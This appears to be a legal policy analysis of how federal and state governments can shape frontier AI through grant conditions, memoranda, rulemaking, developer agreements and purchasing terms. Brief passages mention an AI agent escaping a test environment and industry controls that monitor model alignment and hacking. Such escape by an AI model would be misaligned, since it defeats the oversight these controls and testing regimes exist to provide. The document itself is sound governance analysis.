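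Section 5(a) of the executive order directs NTIA to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for non-deployment money, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". NTIA missed the March 2026 deadline for the notice and published it on 3 September. The notice let states spend some of the leftover money on another round of network building but postponed decisions on other uses. Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026) notes that later guidance would also have to specify which states are ineligible because of their AI laws. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reports that states were still waiting for that guidance at the end of September. It is unclear whether NTIA has since named any state.

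The new building round will reduce the amount at stake. A policy institute at New York Law School told StateScoop that the round could use $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion, which would leave roughly $12 billion to $15 billion.

#### Whether NTIA could exclude a state

NTIA's main difficulty is whether it has the authority to impose such a condition. The BEAD statute says that NTIA "shall make available" the rest of a state's allocation once it approves the state's final plan, and it had approved every state's plan by the end of August 2026. NTIA may take money back for poor performance, waste or fraud, or if a state breaks the rules on distributing funds. None of these grounds mentions AI laws, and one of the distribution rules even requires states to choose companies that can comply with all applicable state laws.

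NTIA's best answer is that it has discretion over how states use the money. It must find that a proposed use is in the public interest, and it may approve uses that the statute doesn't list. That discretion might let NTIA refuse to fund telehealth in every state. It is much harder to see how NTIA could fund telehealth in Texas but refuse the same project in California because of California's rules for frontier developers.

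In 2025 Senate Republicans tried to write an AI condition into the statute as part of a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate later rejected. Cantwell, the Senate Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, argued in the memo *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that the proposal would have let NTIA withdraw all the BEAD money and reissue it with the moratorium attached. A failed bill is weak evidence of what an existing statute means, but this one suggests that supporters of the condition thought they needed new legislation.

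The condition is also only weakly related to the programme. SB 53's disclosure duties do not make it more expensive to run cable to rural homes, although the order tells NTIA to explain how fragmented AI laws threaten broadband projects and the growth of AI applications that rely on fast networks.

The funding condition is unclear, but NTIA could partly fix that. The order does not define "onerous", and states joined the programme years before anyone mentioned AI laws. In *NFIB*, Chief Justice Roberts wrote that Congress may not surprise states with new conditions after they have accepted a programme. If NTIA named the disqualifying laws before states signed agreements for the leftover money, it could at least argue that the states knew the terms.

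Coercion is the states' weakest argument, because the amounts at risk are much closer to those in *Dole* than to those in *NFIB*. Missouri has $900 million at risk, and Wisconsin's governor, Evers (2026), asked NTIA in April to release more than $300 million. These are large sums, but they are one-time grants, and Missouri's would equal about 2% of a single year's state budget. California originally had about $1.9 billion and has accepted $1.4 billion for deployment, so it could lose roughly $500 million, a tiny share of an annual budget above $300 billion.

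A state that sued would also face an obstacle absent from the Rhode Island case. Congress exempted BEAD decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act and let only the federal district court in Washington, D.C., review them, on narrow grounds such as corruption or misconduct. So a state could not simply repeat McConnell's second ground. It could still argue that NTIA exceeded its authority or violated the Constitution, and courts normally require very clear wording before concluding that Congress has barred constitutional claims.

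#### Pressure before any rule

The threat has affected state legislatures even without a final notice. In April 2026, some Missouri lawmakers hesitated over a bill that would always hold a person or company liable for harm caused by AI, because they feared losing the $900 million. Louisiana representatives said they had withdrawn or stopped work on four bills after learning that the White House opposed them. Both accounts appear in Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI BIll Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026).

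Broadband Breakfast's *Roth: NTIA Wants 'Outcome-Driven' Non-Deployment Spending* (2026) reports that NTIA's chief of staff, Brooke Donilon, had said in March that the restriction would reach only "a handful of states", and only laws that directly affect the development and success of AI. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois could fit that description. Missouri's bill might not, but its legislators could not tell whether it did. The delay also makes the threat harder to challenge. McConnell could hear the transport case because the department had already adopted its condition, while a state that sued over an unwritten BEAD notice would risk dismissal for suing too early.

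California's experience with telecoms conditions shows how a dispute might develop once terms exist. The state accepted its $1.4 billion in BEAD funding in November 2026, although consumer advocates feared that the terms would effectively nullify its net neutrality law (Neenan, 2026, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*). Its utilities regulator wrote to the Commerce Department that the terms were vague and did not override state law, but the administration gave the letter little weight (Neenan, 2026, *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*). The letter does not change the agreement California accepted, but if the terms are vague, the state can use *Dole* as a defence against the broader reading.

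### Agreements not to enforce

Section 5(b) covers discretionary grants, which agencies usually award through competition. Each agency must assess whether it may condition these grants on a state not enacting an AI law that conflicts with the President's policy. A state that already has such a law would have to sign an agreement not to enforce it during the grant's performance period, which can last several years.

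The order does not itself impose this condition on any grant. Each agency must find authority for it in the statute behind each programme, so the condition could be authorised for some grants and not others. A condition about AI laws would have an obvious connection to a grant that Congress had created to help states adopt common rules for AI. Adding it to a grant for rural bridges would raise the same problem as the immigration condition.

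Agencies have more discretion here than NTIA has with BEAD, because no state is entitled to win a competition. An agency could also give a state's application a low score without mentioning its AI law, and the state would struggle to prove why it lost. It is unclear whether any state has signed a non-enforcement agreement or lost a grant over an AI law, or whether anyone has sued over section 5.

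A state would do better to challenge the condition before signing than to wait and sue for lost money. In March 2026 the First Circuit largely upheld an injunction against a federal funding freeze but removed the part that required agencies to pay the states. According to Newsmax's *Court Upholds Block on Trump Admin's Sweeping Funding Freeze* (2026), the court relied on a Supreme Court ruling which indicated that suits to recover grant money belong in a specialist court.

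### A governor's promise and a law still in force

Suppose that in March 2027 New York's governor accepts a two-year, $50 million federal grant and signs an agreement that the state will not enforce the RAISE Act during that time. The legislature does not amend the act.

The agreement may name the State of New York, but the governor can bind the state only as far as state law allows. In *Saratoga County Chamber of Commerce v. Pataki* (2003), New York's highest court invalidated an agreement a governor had signed to let a Native American tribe run a casino. The legislature had not approved the agreement, and the court held that the governor had made policy choices that belonged to lawmakers. A promise to suspend the RAISE Act would be even harder to defend, since lawmakers have already chosen the opposite policy.

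The governor could still influence officials in the executive branch, including the head of the Department of Financial Services, whom the governor appoints. That department's RAISE Act office might stop pursuing missing documents. But New Yorkers elect their attorney general separately, and the attorney general could probably sue for the act's main penalties despite the agreement. The federal agency could then stop payments or demand its money back, but it could not dismiss the state's case. The agreement also would not preempt the act, because the terms of a grant contract do not have the force of federal law unless Congress gives them that force.

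The promise would be more reliable if the attorney general also signed. Prosecutors can normally decide which cases to bring, so a signed commitment not to sue would probably hold while that attorney general remained in office, though a successor might refuse to honour it.

A developer would take a serious risk by relying on the governor's promise. The developer is not a party to the agreement, and section 9(c) of the executive order disclaims any enforceable rights against the federal government. The agreement also pauses enforcement but leaves the developer's duties in place. Once the grant ended, the attorney general could sue over reports the developer had failed to make in the meantime, if the time limit for suing had not expired. A large developer that let its disclosure statement lapse for the full two years could face $730,000 in penalties for that failure alone, at $1,000 a day.

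The developer's best defence would be fairness. In *Cox v. Louisiana* (1965), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a civil rights leader for demonstrating near a courthouse, because the police had told him he could demonstrate there. But a promise not to enforce the RAISE Act means only that nobody will sue for now, not that the conduct is allowed, and courts rarely hold a state to a promise that its official had no authority to make. A judge might still reduce the penalty for a developer that had relied on the governor in good faith. To be safe, the developer would have to keep filing until the legislature changed the law.

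## Whether a memorandum between a state and a federal agency can bind developers

A state and a federal agency can cooperate without a grant by signing a memorandum of understanding (MOU). California and CAISI, the federal testing office, could use one to exchange incident reports or to avoid testing the same model twice. An MOU may bind the two governments, but it does not bind a developer that never signed it unless a statute or a valid rule gives it that effect. It may also describe how officials read an existing law, but courts decide what the law means.

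As of early December 2026, no state appears to have signed an MOU about AI with a federal body. The nearest published example is an MOU between two federal bodies, CAISI and the General Services Administration. It covers USAi, a platform through which federal agencies adopt AI tools, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science*.

### Signatories, outsiders and the meaning of the law

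Officials often choose a memorandum of understanding (MOU) because they do not want a contract. They write that each side "intends" to do something, that either may withdraw, and that neither can enforce the document. But if the two sides exchange definite promises that each has the power to make, the MOU can be a contract despite its title.

In the last weeks of the first Trump administration, the Department of Homeland Security signed an agreement with Texas promising 180 days' notice before it relaxed immigration enforcement. On its first day in January 2021, the Biden administration announced a 100-day pause on most deportations without giving that notice. Texas sued, and a federal judge blocked the pause on other grounds, leaving open whether the agreement bound the department. Even a clear promise might not have helped Texas much, because federal courts generally refuse to order an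 agency to perform a contract.

If California and CAISI agreed on something a developer must do, a developer that was not a party to the agreement could argue that it is not bound. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), a restaurant worker had agreed to take employment disputes to arbitration. The Supreme Court held that this did not stop the federal employment agency from suing the restaurant, because "a contract cannot bind a nonparty."

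The two governments could also try to settle what a statute means in an MOU. They might agree, for example, that an AI agent's escape from a test environment always counts as a "critical safety incident" under SB 53. A California court would interpret SB 53 for itself, though it would give their reading some weight if officials who knew the subject had reached it carefully and held to it consistently. The court would probably reject this reading, since the statute also requires injury, catastrophic harm or a particular kind of deception.

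Utah's legislature has given some agreements a larger role. Its *H.B. 320* defines a "joint interpretation agreement", in which a company, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and another public body clarify how a state law applies to AI. The office can also agree with a company and its regulator to adjust a specific rule during a limited test. These agreements rest on a state statute and include the company, and neither is true of a bare MOU between California and CAISI.

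### Two agencies cannot create a power by agreement

Under the Supreme Court's rule in the Louisiana telephone case, a federal agency cannot act until Congress gives it power, even if a state consents. California courts likewise limit state agencies to the powers that the state's constitution and statutes give them. If neither California's Office of Emergency Services nor CAISI has the power to demand access to a model, signing a memorandum with each other cannot give it to them.

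An agency may not simply hand its power to another government. In *United States Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), the FCC had let state commissions decide which parts of a local telephone network its owner had to lease to rivals. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, struck down the arrangement because Congress had given that decision to the FCC. The court accepted that agencies may get facts and advice from outsiders. CAISI could therefore advise California on whether a model is dangerous, but state officials would still have to make any decision that a California statute assigned to them.

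### When a federal agency needs a rule

A federal agency that has power over companies must normally use notice-and-comment rulemaking to create new duties. Because agencies are tempted to use something quicker, courts look at what a document does and largely ignore its title. In *American Mining Congress v. Mine Safety and Health Administration* (1993), the D.C. Circuit said that a document is a legislative rule if any of these is true:

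- without it, the agency would lack an adequate legal basis for enforcing the duty;
- the agency published it in the Code of Federal Regulations;
- the agency expressly relied on its general power to make rules;
- it effectively amends an earlier legislative rule.

Later decisions give publication little weight. The mining agency won because its regulations already required mine operators to report diagnosed lung disease, and the challenged letters only explained which chest X-rays counted as a diagnosis. Developers have no comparable duty for CAISI to explain. If CAISI told them that they must hand over models, the instruction would be the only legal basis for that requirement, which would make it a legislative rule. Asking for public comments would not make the rule valid, because no statute lets CAISI issue it.

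An agency can issue a policy statement without notice and comment only if the statement leaves officials free to depart from it in individual cases. CAISI could use such a statement to announce that it will usually ask for 30 days with a new model, but not to require developers to grant that time.

The D.C. Circuit applies the Administrative Procedure Act's exemption for grants, benefits and contracts only when one of them is clearly and directly involved, so a contract between CAISI and California would not exempt a duty they tried to impose on a third party.

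#### A voluntary programme backed by a threat

In *Chamber of Commerce v. Department of Labor* (1999), the D.C. Circuit considered a programme that companies were formally free to decline. The federal workplace safety agency, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), had selected about 12,500 relatively dangerous workplaces. It planned to inspect each one unless the employer adopted a comprehensive safety programme that OSHA approved, as the Federalist Society's *D.C. Circuit Vacates OSHA Directive* explains. Joining cut an employer's chance of a full inspection by 70% to 90%. The programme's standards exceeded legal requirements in some respects, according to the D.C. Circuit's opinion (1999).

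OSHA argued that nobody had to join the programme and that it was free to inspect these workplaces anyway. The court disagreed because OSHA was using the threat of inspections to pressure employers into accepting duties it had never put through rulemaking. The court called the programme's voluntary form "a veil for the threat it obscures" and struck down the directive for lack of notice and comment. Relias Media's *DOL defends partnership program in court* reports that more than 10,000 employers, 87% of those invited, had accepted. OSHA took this as support for the programme, but some employers may have joined only to avoid inspections.

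CAISI cannot threaten developers with inspections, so this ruling does not cast doubt on its present agreements with them. The ruling would become relevant if an agency with enforcement powers backed CAISI's requests for access. If the FTC announced that it would investigate every developer that refused CAISI 30 days' access, each investigation might be lawful on its own, but a developer could argue that the FTC had in effect made access compulsory without issuing a rule.

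### State limits on informal rules

California forbids its agencies to enforce "underground regulations", which are general rules that an agency has not put through the state's own rulemaking procedure. The leading case is *Tidewater Marine Western v. Bradshaw* (1996). State labour officials had a written policy on when California's wage rules covered the crews of boats in the Santa Barbara Channel, and the boats' operators challenged it. The California Supreme Court held that a policy is a regulation if it meets two conditions:

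1. The agency intends to apply it generally, and not just in one case.
2. It implements, interprets or makes specific the law that the agency administers, or governs the agency's procedure.

A policy that covers only a small class can still be general if it declares how officials will decide that class of cases. The court held that the labour policy was void, but it then interpreted the wage rules independently and found that they could cover the crews without the policy. An invalid MOU would similarly leave SB 53 in force, and developers would still have to comply with the statute.

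California exempts a rule from its rulemaking procedure if the rule is directed at a specifically named person or a group of persons and does not apply generally throughout the state. A memorandum about two named developers would fit this exemption better than one about every company above a compute threshold. But if those two were the only companies above the threshold, a court might suspect that officials had named them to avoid the procedure. The exemption covers only the procedure, so California would still need a statute that let it impose the duties in the memorandum.

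New York has a similar requirement. Its State Administrative Procedure Act covers agency statements of general applicability that implement or apply law, but not explanatory statements that have no legal effect of their own. In *Schwartfigure v. Hartnett* (1994), the Labor Department recovered overpaid unemployment benefits by withholding half of a claimant's current benefits. The state's highest court held that the department needed a formal rule because it applied the percentage to everyone, whatever their circumstances. A fixed 30-day period for every frontier developer would need a formal rule for the same reason.

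Illinois defines a rule more broadly, expressly including general statements that interpret law or policy. An Illinois agency cannot rely on an unfiled rule against anyone. A party that persuades a court to invalidate a rule can recover its legal fees, so a developer there would risk less by suing.

### Agreements that carry force because of a statute

Some federal-state agreements change what companies must do. The clearest example is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's system of agreement states, which Congress created in 1959 (42 U.S.C. 2021). A governor certifies that the state has an adequate programme for controlling radiation hazards and wants to regulate certain radioactive materials itself. The commission must find the programme adequate and compatible with its own, and it publishes the proposed agreement for comment. Once both sides sign, the commission gives up most of its authority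 over those materials in that state. It keeps control of nuclear power plants and can take back the authority it gave up if the state's programme becomes inadequate.

About 40 states have such agreements, including California, New York and Illinois. A hospital in Los Angeles that uses radioactive material gets its licence from California and is bound by the state's radiation law, not by the agreement. The agreement removes the federal obstacle to that law because Congress provided that it would.

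Workplace safety law works similarly. In *Gade v. National Solid Wastes Management Association* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a state may not regulate a workplace hazard covered by a federal standard unless the Labor Department has approved the state's plan. California's approved plan covers most private employers, while those of New York and Illinois cover only state and local government workers. A state with a plan must have standards at least as effective as the federal ones. *Government Code section 11359*, published by Public.Law, makes this a requirement of California law too. Employers covered by California's plan must obey the state's regulations, and state inspectors can penalise those that don't.

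OSHA also has a programme that depends partly on the employer's consent. Small businesses can ask state consultants for a free safety visit. In 2000 the service covered 48 states under cooperative agreements, according to its final rule (OSHA, 2000). An employer that accepts a visit must correct any serious hazards the consultant finds, or the consultant may refer the employer to inspectors. This duty rests on a statute, a published rule and the employer's own request.

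Congress has not created a comparable scheme for AI. It could, for instance, let a state with an approved programme run tests of frontier models that federal agencies would accept. Until Congress creates such a scheme, a state gains no authority by calling itself an AI "agreement state".

#### Agreements to share information

An MOU under which officials exchange information needs much less legal support, because it regulates only the officials. California already has most of the legal authority it would need. SB 53 lets the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services send incident reports to the federal government, but they must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, according to AGORA's text of the law. Another California statute requires the state's cybersecurity centre to coordinate closely with the Department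 of Homeland Security, according to Counsel Stack. In New York, the RAISE Act office may share developers' quarterly risk assessments with other authorities, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*.

New York would gain more from such an agreement than the federal government would. Governor Kathy Hochul has launched a state programme at Binghamton University, with more than 80 scientists, to test AI models. But the programme can study only what companies disclose publicly, Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports, while CAISI sees models before their release. CAISI could not freely share what it has learned, because the federal Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' confidential information without legal authority. CAISI's agreements with developers may restrict sharing further.

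A Food and Drug Administration regulation allows the agency to share companies' confidential commercial information with state officials who have the legal authority to protect it and have promised in writing to do so. CAISI and New York could use a similar arrangement if each developer agreed, or if Congress authorised it. The MOU could then set security rules and name the people who may see the results. It could not require a developer to give CAISI anything more.

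### When Congress must approve

The Constitution's Compact Clause bars a state from entering into an agreement "with another State, or with a foreign Power" without Congress's consent. The clause does not apply to a memorandum between California and CAISI, because CAISI is part of the federal government.

The Compact Clause covers agreements among states, but the Supreme Court reads its requirement of congressional consent narrowly. Since *Virginia v. Tennessee* (1893), the Court has required consent only for agreements that could increase the states' power and encroach on federal authority. In *U.S. Steel v. Multistate Tax Commission* (1978), it upheld a tax compact that Congress had never approved. The compact's joint commission had no powers that the member states lacked individually, each state decided whether to adopt the commission's rules, and any state could leave.

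In the autumn of 2026, Governors Wes Moore of Maryland and Mike Braun of Indiana began organising a bipartisan group to develop an AI framework, according to CBS News' *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction*. The group can write model legislation or compare incident reports without Congress's consent. The need for consent would be much clearer if the states created a joint body that could block a model's release nationwide and agreed that none could withdraw.

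States can also benefit from seeking congressional consent when the Constitution does not require it. In *Cuyler v. Adams* (1981), the Supreme Court held that congressional consent turns an interstate agreement into federal law if Congress could have legislated on the subject. An AI compact approved by Congress could therefore override conflicting state laws, and the act granting consent could also permit any burden the compact places on interstate commerce.

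The clause would also cover an agreement between California and a foreign government, such as one with Britain's AI Security Institute. The first Trump administration used the clause to challenge California's agreement with Quebec to link their carbon markets. In *United States v. California* (2020), a federal judge upheld the agreement, partly because California could end it and had gained no power over the federal government. A promise to exchange research on AI testing would be even easier to defend.

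### California, CAISI and 30 days' access

Suppose that California's Office of Emergency Services and CAISI sign an MOU with four terms in March 2027. Redwood, a large developer that did not sign the MOU, gives CAISI access to a new model and releases the model 10 days later.

| Term | Legal effect |
|---|---|
| The two offices will meet monthly and share incident reports | Valid, within the limits on confidential information |
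| Every large frontier developer must give CAISI access to a new model 30 days before release | No effect on Redwood |
| California will treat a refusal as a violation of SB 53 | Invalid |
| Access for 30 days will satisfy SB 53's incident-reporting duty | Invalid |

The second term cannot bind developers because neither office has the power to impose it. SB 53 requires developers to publish documents and send reports to the state, but not to give anybody access to a model, and no statute lets CAISI demand access. California's Emergency Services Act, in the edition published by the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, lets the state cooperate with federal officials and, in a separate section, commandeer private property. But the power to commandeer is for emergencies, so it does not cover the routine release of a model.

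The third term is an underground regulation under *Tidewater* because it declares how officials will treat a class of companies under the law they administer. Putting it through rulemaking would not make it valid, since a California regulation must be consistent with its statute. SB 53 does not penalise what Redwood did, so a court would dismiss a penalty suit based on the missing 20 days.

California could not honor the fourth term either, because SB 53's equivalence clause covers only federal standards for incident reporting, and access before release is not such a standard. A developer that relied on this term and failed to report a later incident would still risk a fine.

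#### Rebuilding it by statute

California's legislature could impose the duty itself by statute. For example, the statute could bar a large frontier developer from offering a new frontier model in California until 30 days after it has given CAISI, or a designated independent verification organization, access for testing. The attorney general would enforce it.

The law needs to allow an alternative to CAISI because California cannot order a federal office to test anything. If CAISI were short of staff or changed its policy, a law that named it alone could stop every release in the state. The waiting period should also end after 30 days whether or not the tester has finished, so that CAISI does not gain a veto the legislature never gave it. Limiting the duty to models offered in California would reduce the interstate commerce problem, though developers that publish their models' weights would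 in practice have to wait everywhere.

The legislature would also have to define "access." Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST (2026). Those versions reveal more about what a model can do, but leaking one would be more dangerous, so the statute would need security rules.

A developer might also argue that a compulsory inspection of its model is a search under the Fourth Amendment. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand, because owners could be penalised for refusing before they had a chance to challenge the demand. California could avoid that problem by letting developers contest a demand before a neutral official.

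Such a law would be in line with the recommendations that Newsom published in November, which include mandatory standards and independent testing. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) contrasts these measures with the voluntary approach in Washington. Congress could instead create a similar nationwide duty, as the Gottheimer bill would.

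#### Rebuilding it by rule

The legislature could also enact the basic duty and let the Office of Emergency Services decide the details, such as what kind of access testers need. The office would publish a proposal, take comments for at least 45 days and respond to them. California's Office of Administrative Law would then check that the rule was clear, necessary and authorized by the statute. A separate MOU with CAISI could cover practical matters such as scheduling.

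New York's RAISE Act office may need new legislation before it can require developers to hand over a working model and wait 30 days. The office has a general power to make rules, but the act specifically mentions additional reporting and publication requirements. A developer could argue that the legislature would also have mentioned this much heavier duty if it had meant to allow it.

#### Rebuilding it through an equivalence clause

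An equivalence clause works only if state law imposes a duty that the federal standard can satisfy. California could require independent testing before release and then accept 30 days of testing by CAISI as one way to comply. Developers that did not want to deal with the federal government could hire a private tester instead.

Before SB 53 passed, OpenAI asked for a broader provision. *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), a letter to Newsom from the company's chief global affairs officer, proposed that California treat developers as compliant with its frontier rules once they had signed a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. Lehane argued that CAISI can do tests that a state cannot, because some require sensitive information and national security expertise. That is a good reason for a state to accept CAISI's testing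 in place of its own, but not to excuse a developer from publishing a framework or reporting incidents, which testing does not replace. The proposal would also have let companies negotiate different terms with the agency and all count as compliant. SB 53, enacted the month after the letter, contains only the narrower equivalence clause.

#### Rebuilding it by consent

The quickest fix is to change "must" to "may". California and CAISI could invite developers to provide 30 days' access, and each developer could decide whether to sign its own agreement with CAISI, as several already have.

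A developer's consent could also give California a commitment to enforce. If Redwood's safety framework under SB 53 had promised CAISI 30 days with every new model before release, the attorney general could have sought a penalty when Redwood released the model after 10 days. Redwood could still have removed the promise before the release and published the change up to 30 days after making it.

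## Conditions that developers accept by agreement

A contract can bind a person or company to duties that no agency could have imposed by rule. When Frank Snepp joined the CIA, he promised to submit anything he wrote about the agency for review before publication. He later published a book on the fall of Saigon without submitting it. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court awarded the government his profits from the book, although the government did not claim in the case that it revealed secrets. A general rule requiring authors to clear manuscripts with officials would almost certainly violate the First Amendment, but Snepp had voluntarily accepted the duty when he took a position of trust.

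A duty can also survive preemption because the company agreed to it. Federal law bars states from enforcing laws related to airlines' prices, routes or services. In *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), travellers sued because the airline had devalued frequent flyer miles they had already earned. The Supreme Court let their contract claims proceed because those claims sought to enforce the airline's own promises, not a policy chosen by the state. The case gives less support to duties in a contract with the state itself, because the state may be using the contract to pursue a policy.

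An agreement normally binds a developer in this way only if each side gives something in exchange. The officials who sign must also have legal authority over what they are trading, and someone must be able to enforce the promise in court. Four recent instruments meet these conditions to very different degrees.

| Instrument | What the developer promises | What it gets | Who can enforce it | Likely remedy |
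|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's memorandum with California | Nonprofit control, a safety committee that can halt releases, notice of major changes | No objection to its restructuring | The attorney general | A court order to perform |
| CAISI testing agreements | Access to models for testing | Expert findings and a working relationship | Unclear | Probably none beyond ending cooperation |
| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | Nothing specified | Nobody, as a contract | None in contract |
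| State purchasing terms | Whatever the contract requires | Payment | The state, as the customer | Cancellation, damages or loss of future business |

### OpenAI's memorandum with California

OpenAI began as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In 2024 it planned a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control over its business. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, could intervene because they supervise charities. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

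Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 and coordinated it with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. In September 2025, after reports of deaths among young chatbot users, the two told OpenAI's board that their offices would require and enforce safe deployment, according to MLex. By then OpenAI had changed its plan so that the nonprofit would keep control of a new public benefit corporation, a type of company that pursues a stated public purpose alongside profit.

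OpenAI and Bonta's office signed an MOU on 27 October 2025. In the text from the California Attorney General (2025), Bonta agrees not to object to the restructuring, provided that the information OpenAI gave him was accurate and nothing material had changed. OpenAI's main commitments on safety are:

- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that passes the company's own risk thresholds.
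- When the company's directors decide safety and security questions, they may consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The committee's chair serves on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, and can attend all of the company's board meetings.
- Senior company staff will be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.
- The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to certain major changes, such as a change of control or mission. The attorney general can hire experts to review them at the nonprofit's expense.

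Jennings issued a statement of no objection the next day, after securing very similar commitments on the committee, the mission and nonprofit control. Her office also gets advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance. Delaware's announcement does not describe a process for resolving disputes, but Jennings could use her ordinary powers over charities.

Despite its title, the California document looks like a contract. Its signatories declared that they had authority to bind their parties, both parties accepted the jurisdiction of the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither can end the agreement alone. Because the agreement sets no penalty for a breach and California would struggle to prove a financial loss, the attorney general would probably ask a judge to order OpenAI to do what it had promised.

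If the committee stops the release of a model that helps novices make biological weapons and OpenAI releases it anyway, the attorney general could ask the court to enforce the committee's decision. But if the committee approves the model, OpenAI has not broken this promise, however dangerous the model is, and the memorandum gives the state no power of its own to stop the release.

The nonprofit also keeps considerable freedom to weaken the arrangement. Its control lasts only while it holds a special class of shares, and its own board decides whether to give them up. It must notify the attorney general of a material change to the committee's authority, but the memorandum does not require his approval. He would have to rely on charity law to block such a change.

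Critics doubted the arrangement from the start. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The safety committee's formal powers partly address his objection, but only if its members are willing to use them against the company's commercial interests.

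The memorandum reserves both sides' rights in other disputes, so it did not prevent California from suing OpenAI in November 2026.

### CAISI's testing agreements

CAISI, the federal testing office, had no comparable power to bargain with. The 2024 versions of its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were memoranda of understanding that set up a framework for access to major new models, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The current agreements with five developers, which CAISI announced in May 2026, cover testing before and after release and allow work in classified environments. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part.

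The agreements do not appear to be public, so it is unclear whether a developer must provide every new model, how long CAISI may test a model, or whether either side can withdraw at any time. CAISI's announcement describes voluntary improvements to products and mentions no penalties.

Even if the agreements are contracts, CAISI would gain little by suing. If a developer withheld a model, the government would find it hard to calculate damages for the missed test, and a judge might hesitate to order a research collaboration that depends on trust. Developers have better reasons to cooperate than the threat of a lawsuit. CAISI's evaluators can draw on national security expertise that developers lack, and a developer may want to stay on good terms with a government that also buys its products.

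This wider relationship lets officials ask for things that no agreement requires. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (October 2026) reported that the Trump administration asked developers including OpenAI and Anthropic not to give Britain's AI Security Institute new models before release, then reversed its position. A company might well follow such a request even with no legal duty to do so.

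### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

The Joint Commitment is the formal title of the one-page White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026. Each company promises four layers of control, which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes at length:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that it does not hack other systems.
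2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees this work and receives the reports.

The companies also promise to meet regularly to set standards. President Trump signed the document too, but it does not commit the government to anything in return. It acknowledges only that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time".

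The original text had no deadlines. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. Also by 31 January, they will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The dates make it easier for outsiders to spot a broken promise. But no date has been set for the auditors to finish their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

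Other laws could give these promises some legal force. If a company told customers that it followed the commitment but never hired an auditor, the FTC or a state could accuse it of deceptive practices. A large frontier developer could also make the promise enforceable in California by copying it into its SB 53 safety framework. In both cases a statute would create the legal duty, and the accord would only help define what the company had promised.

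In a Cato Institute post, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls the commitment a positive step towards self-regulation that leaves other questions open. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. The commitment partly supports his objection, because a company that finds an audit too costly can refuse it without breaking a contract.

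Competitors also take a legal risk when they set standards together. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that the regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and notes that plaintiffs have already sued developers over alleged coordination to slow AI development. Developers could fairly easily defend an agreement on how to test for bioweapons knowledge, but an agreement to delay releases would be much riskier because customers lose when competitors jointly hold back products.

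### When a state is the customer

A state can also ask for safeguards as a buyer. In March 2026, Governor Newsom signed Executive Order N-5-26, in which he directed state purchasing officials to develop certifications where AI companies would explain their safeguards against problems such as illegal content and civil rights violations. A company would be bound only after it signed a contract containing such terms. It is unclear whether the state has added such terms to its contracts yet.

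If a company broke the state's purchasing terms, California could cancel the contract or sue for damages. If the company knowingly made a false certification to get paid, the state could also sue under its False Claims Act, which allows triple damages.

Courts give states more freedom as buyers than as regulators. Under the market participant doctrine, a state that buys or sells like a private business usually escapes both preemption and the dormant Commerce Clause. The leading preemption case is *Building & Construction Trades Council v. Associated Builders & Contractors* (1993), known as *Boston Harbor*. A Massachusetts agency had to clean up the harbour, at an expected cost of $6.1 billion, and required every contractor to accept a labour agreement that banned strikes for ten years. Non-union contractors argued that federal labour law preempted the requirement. The Supreme Court unanimously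 disagreed, because a private owner could have imposed the same term to keep its project on schedule.

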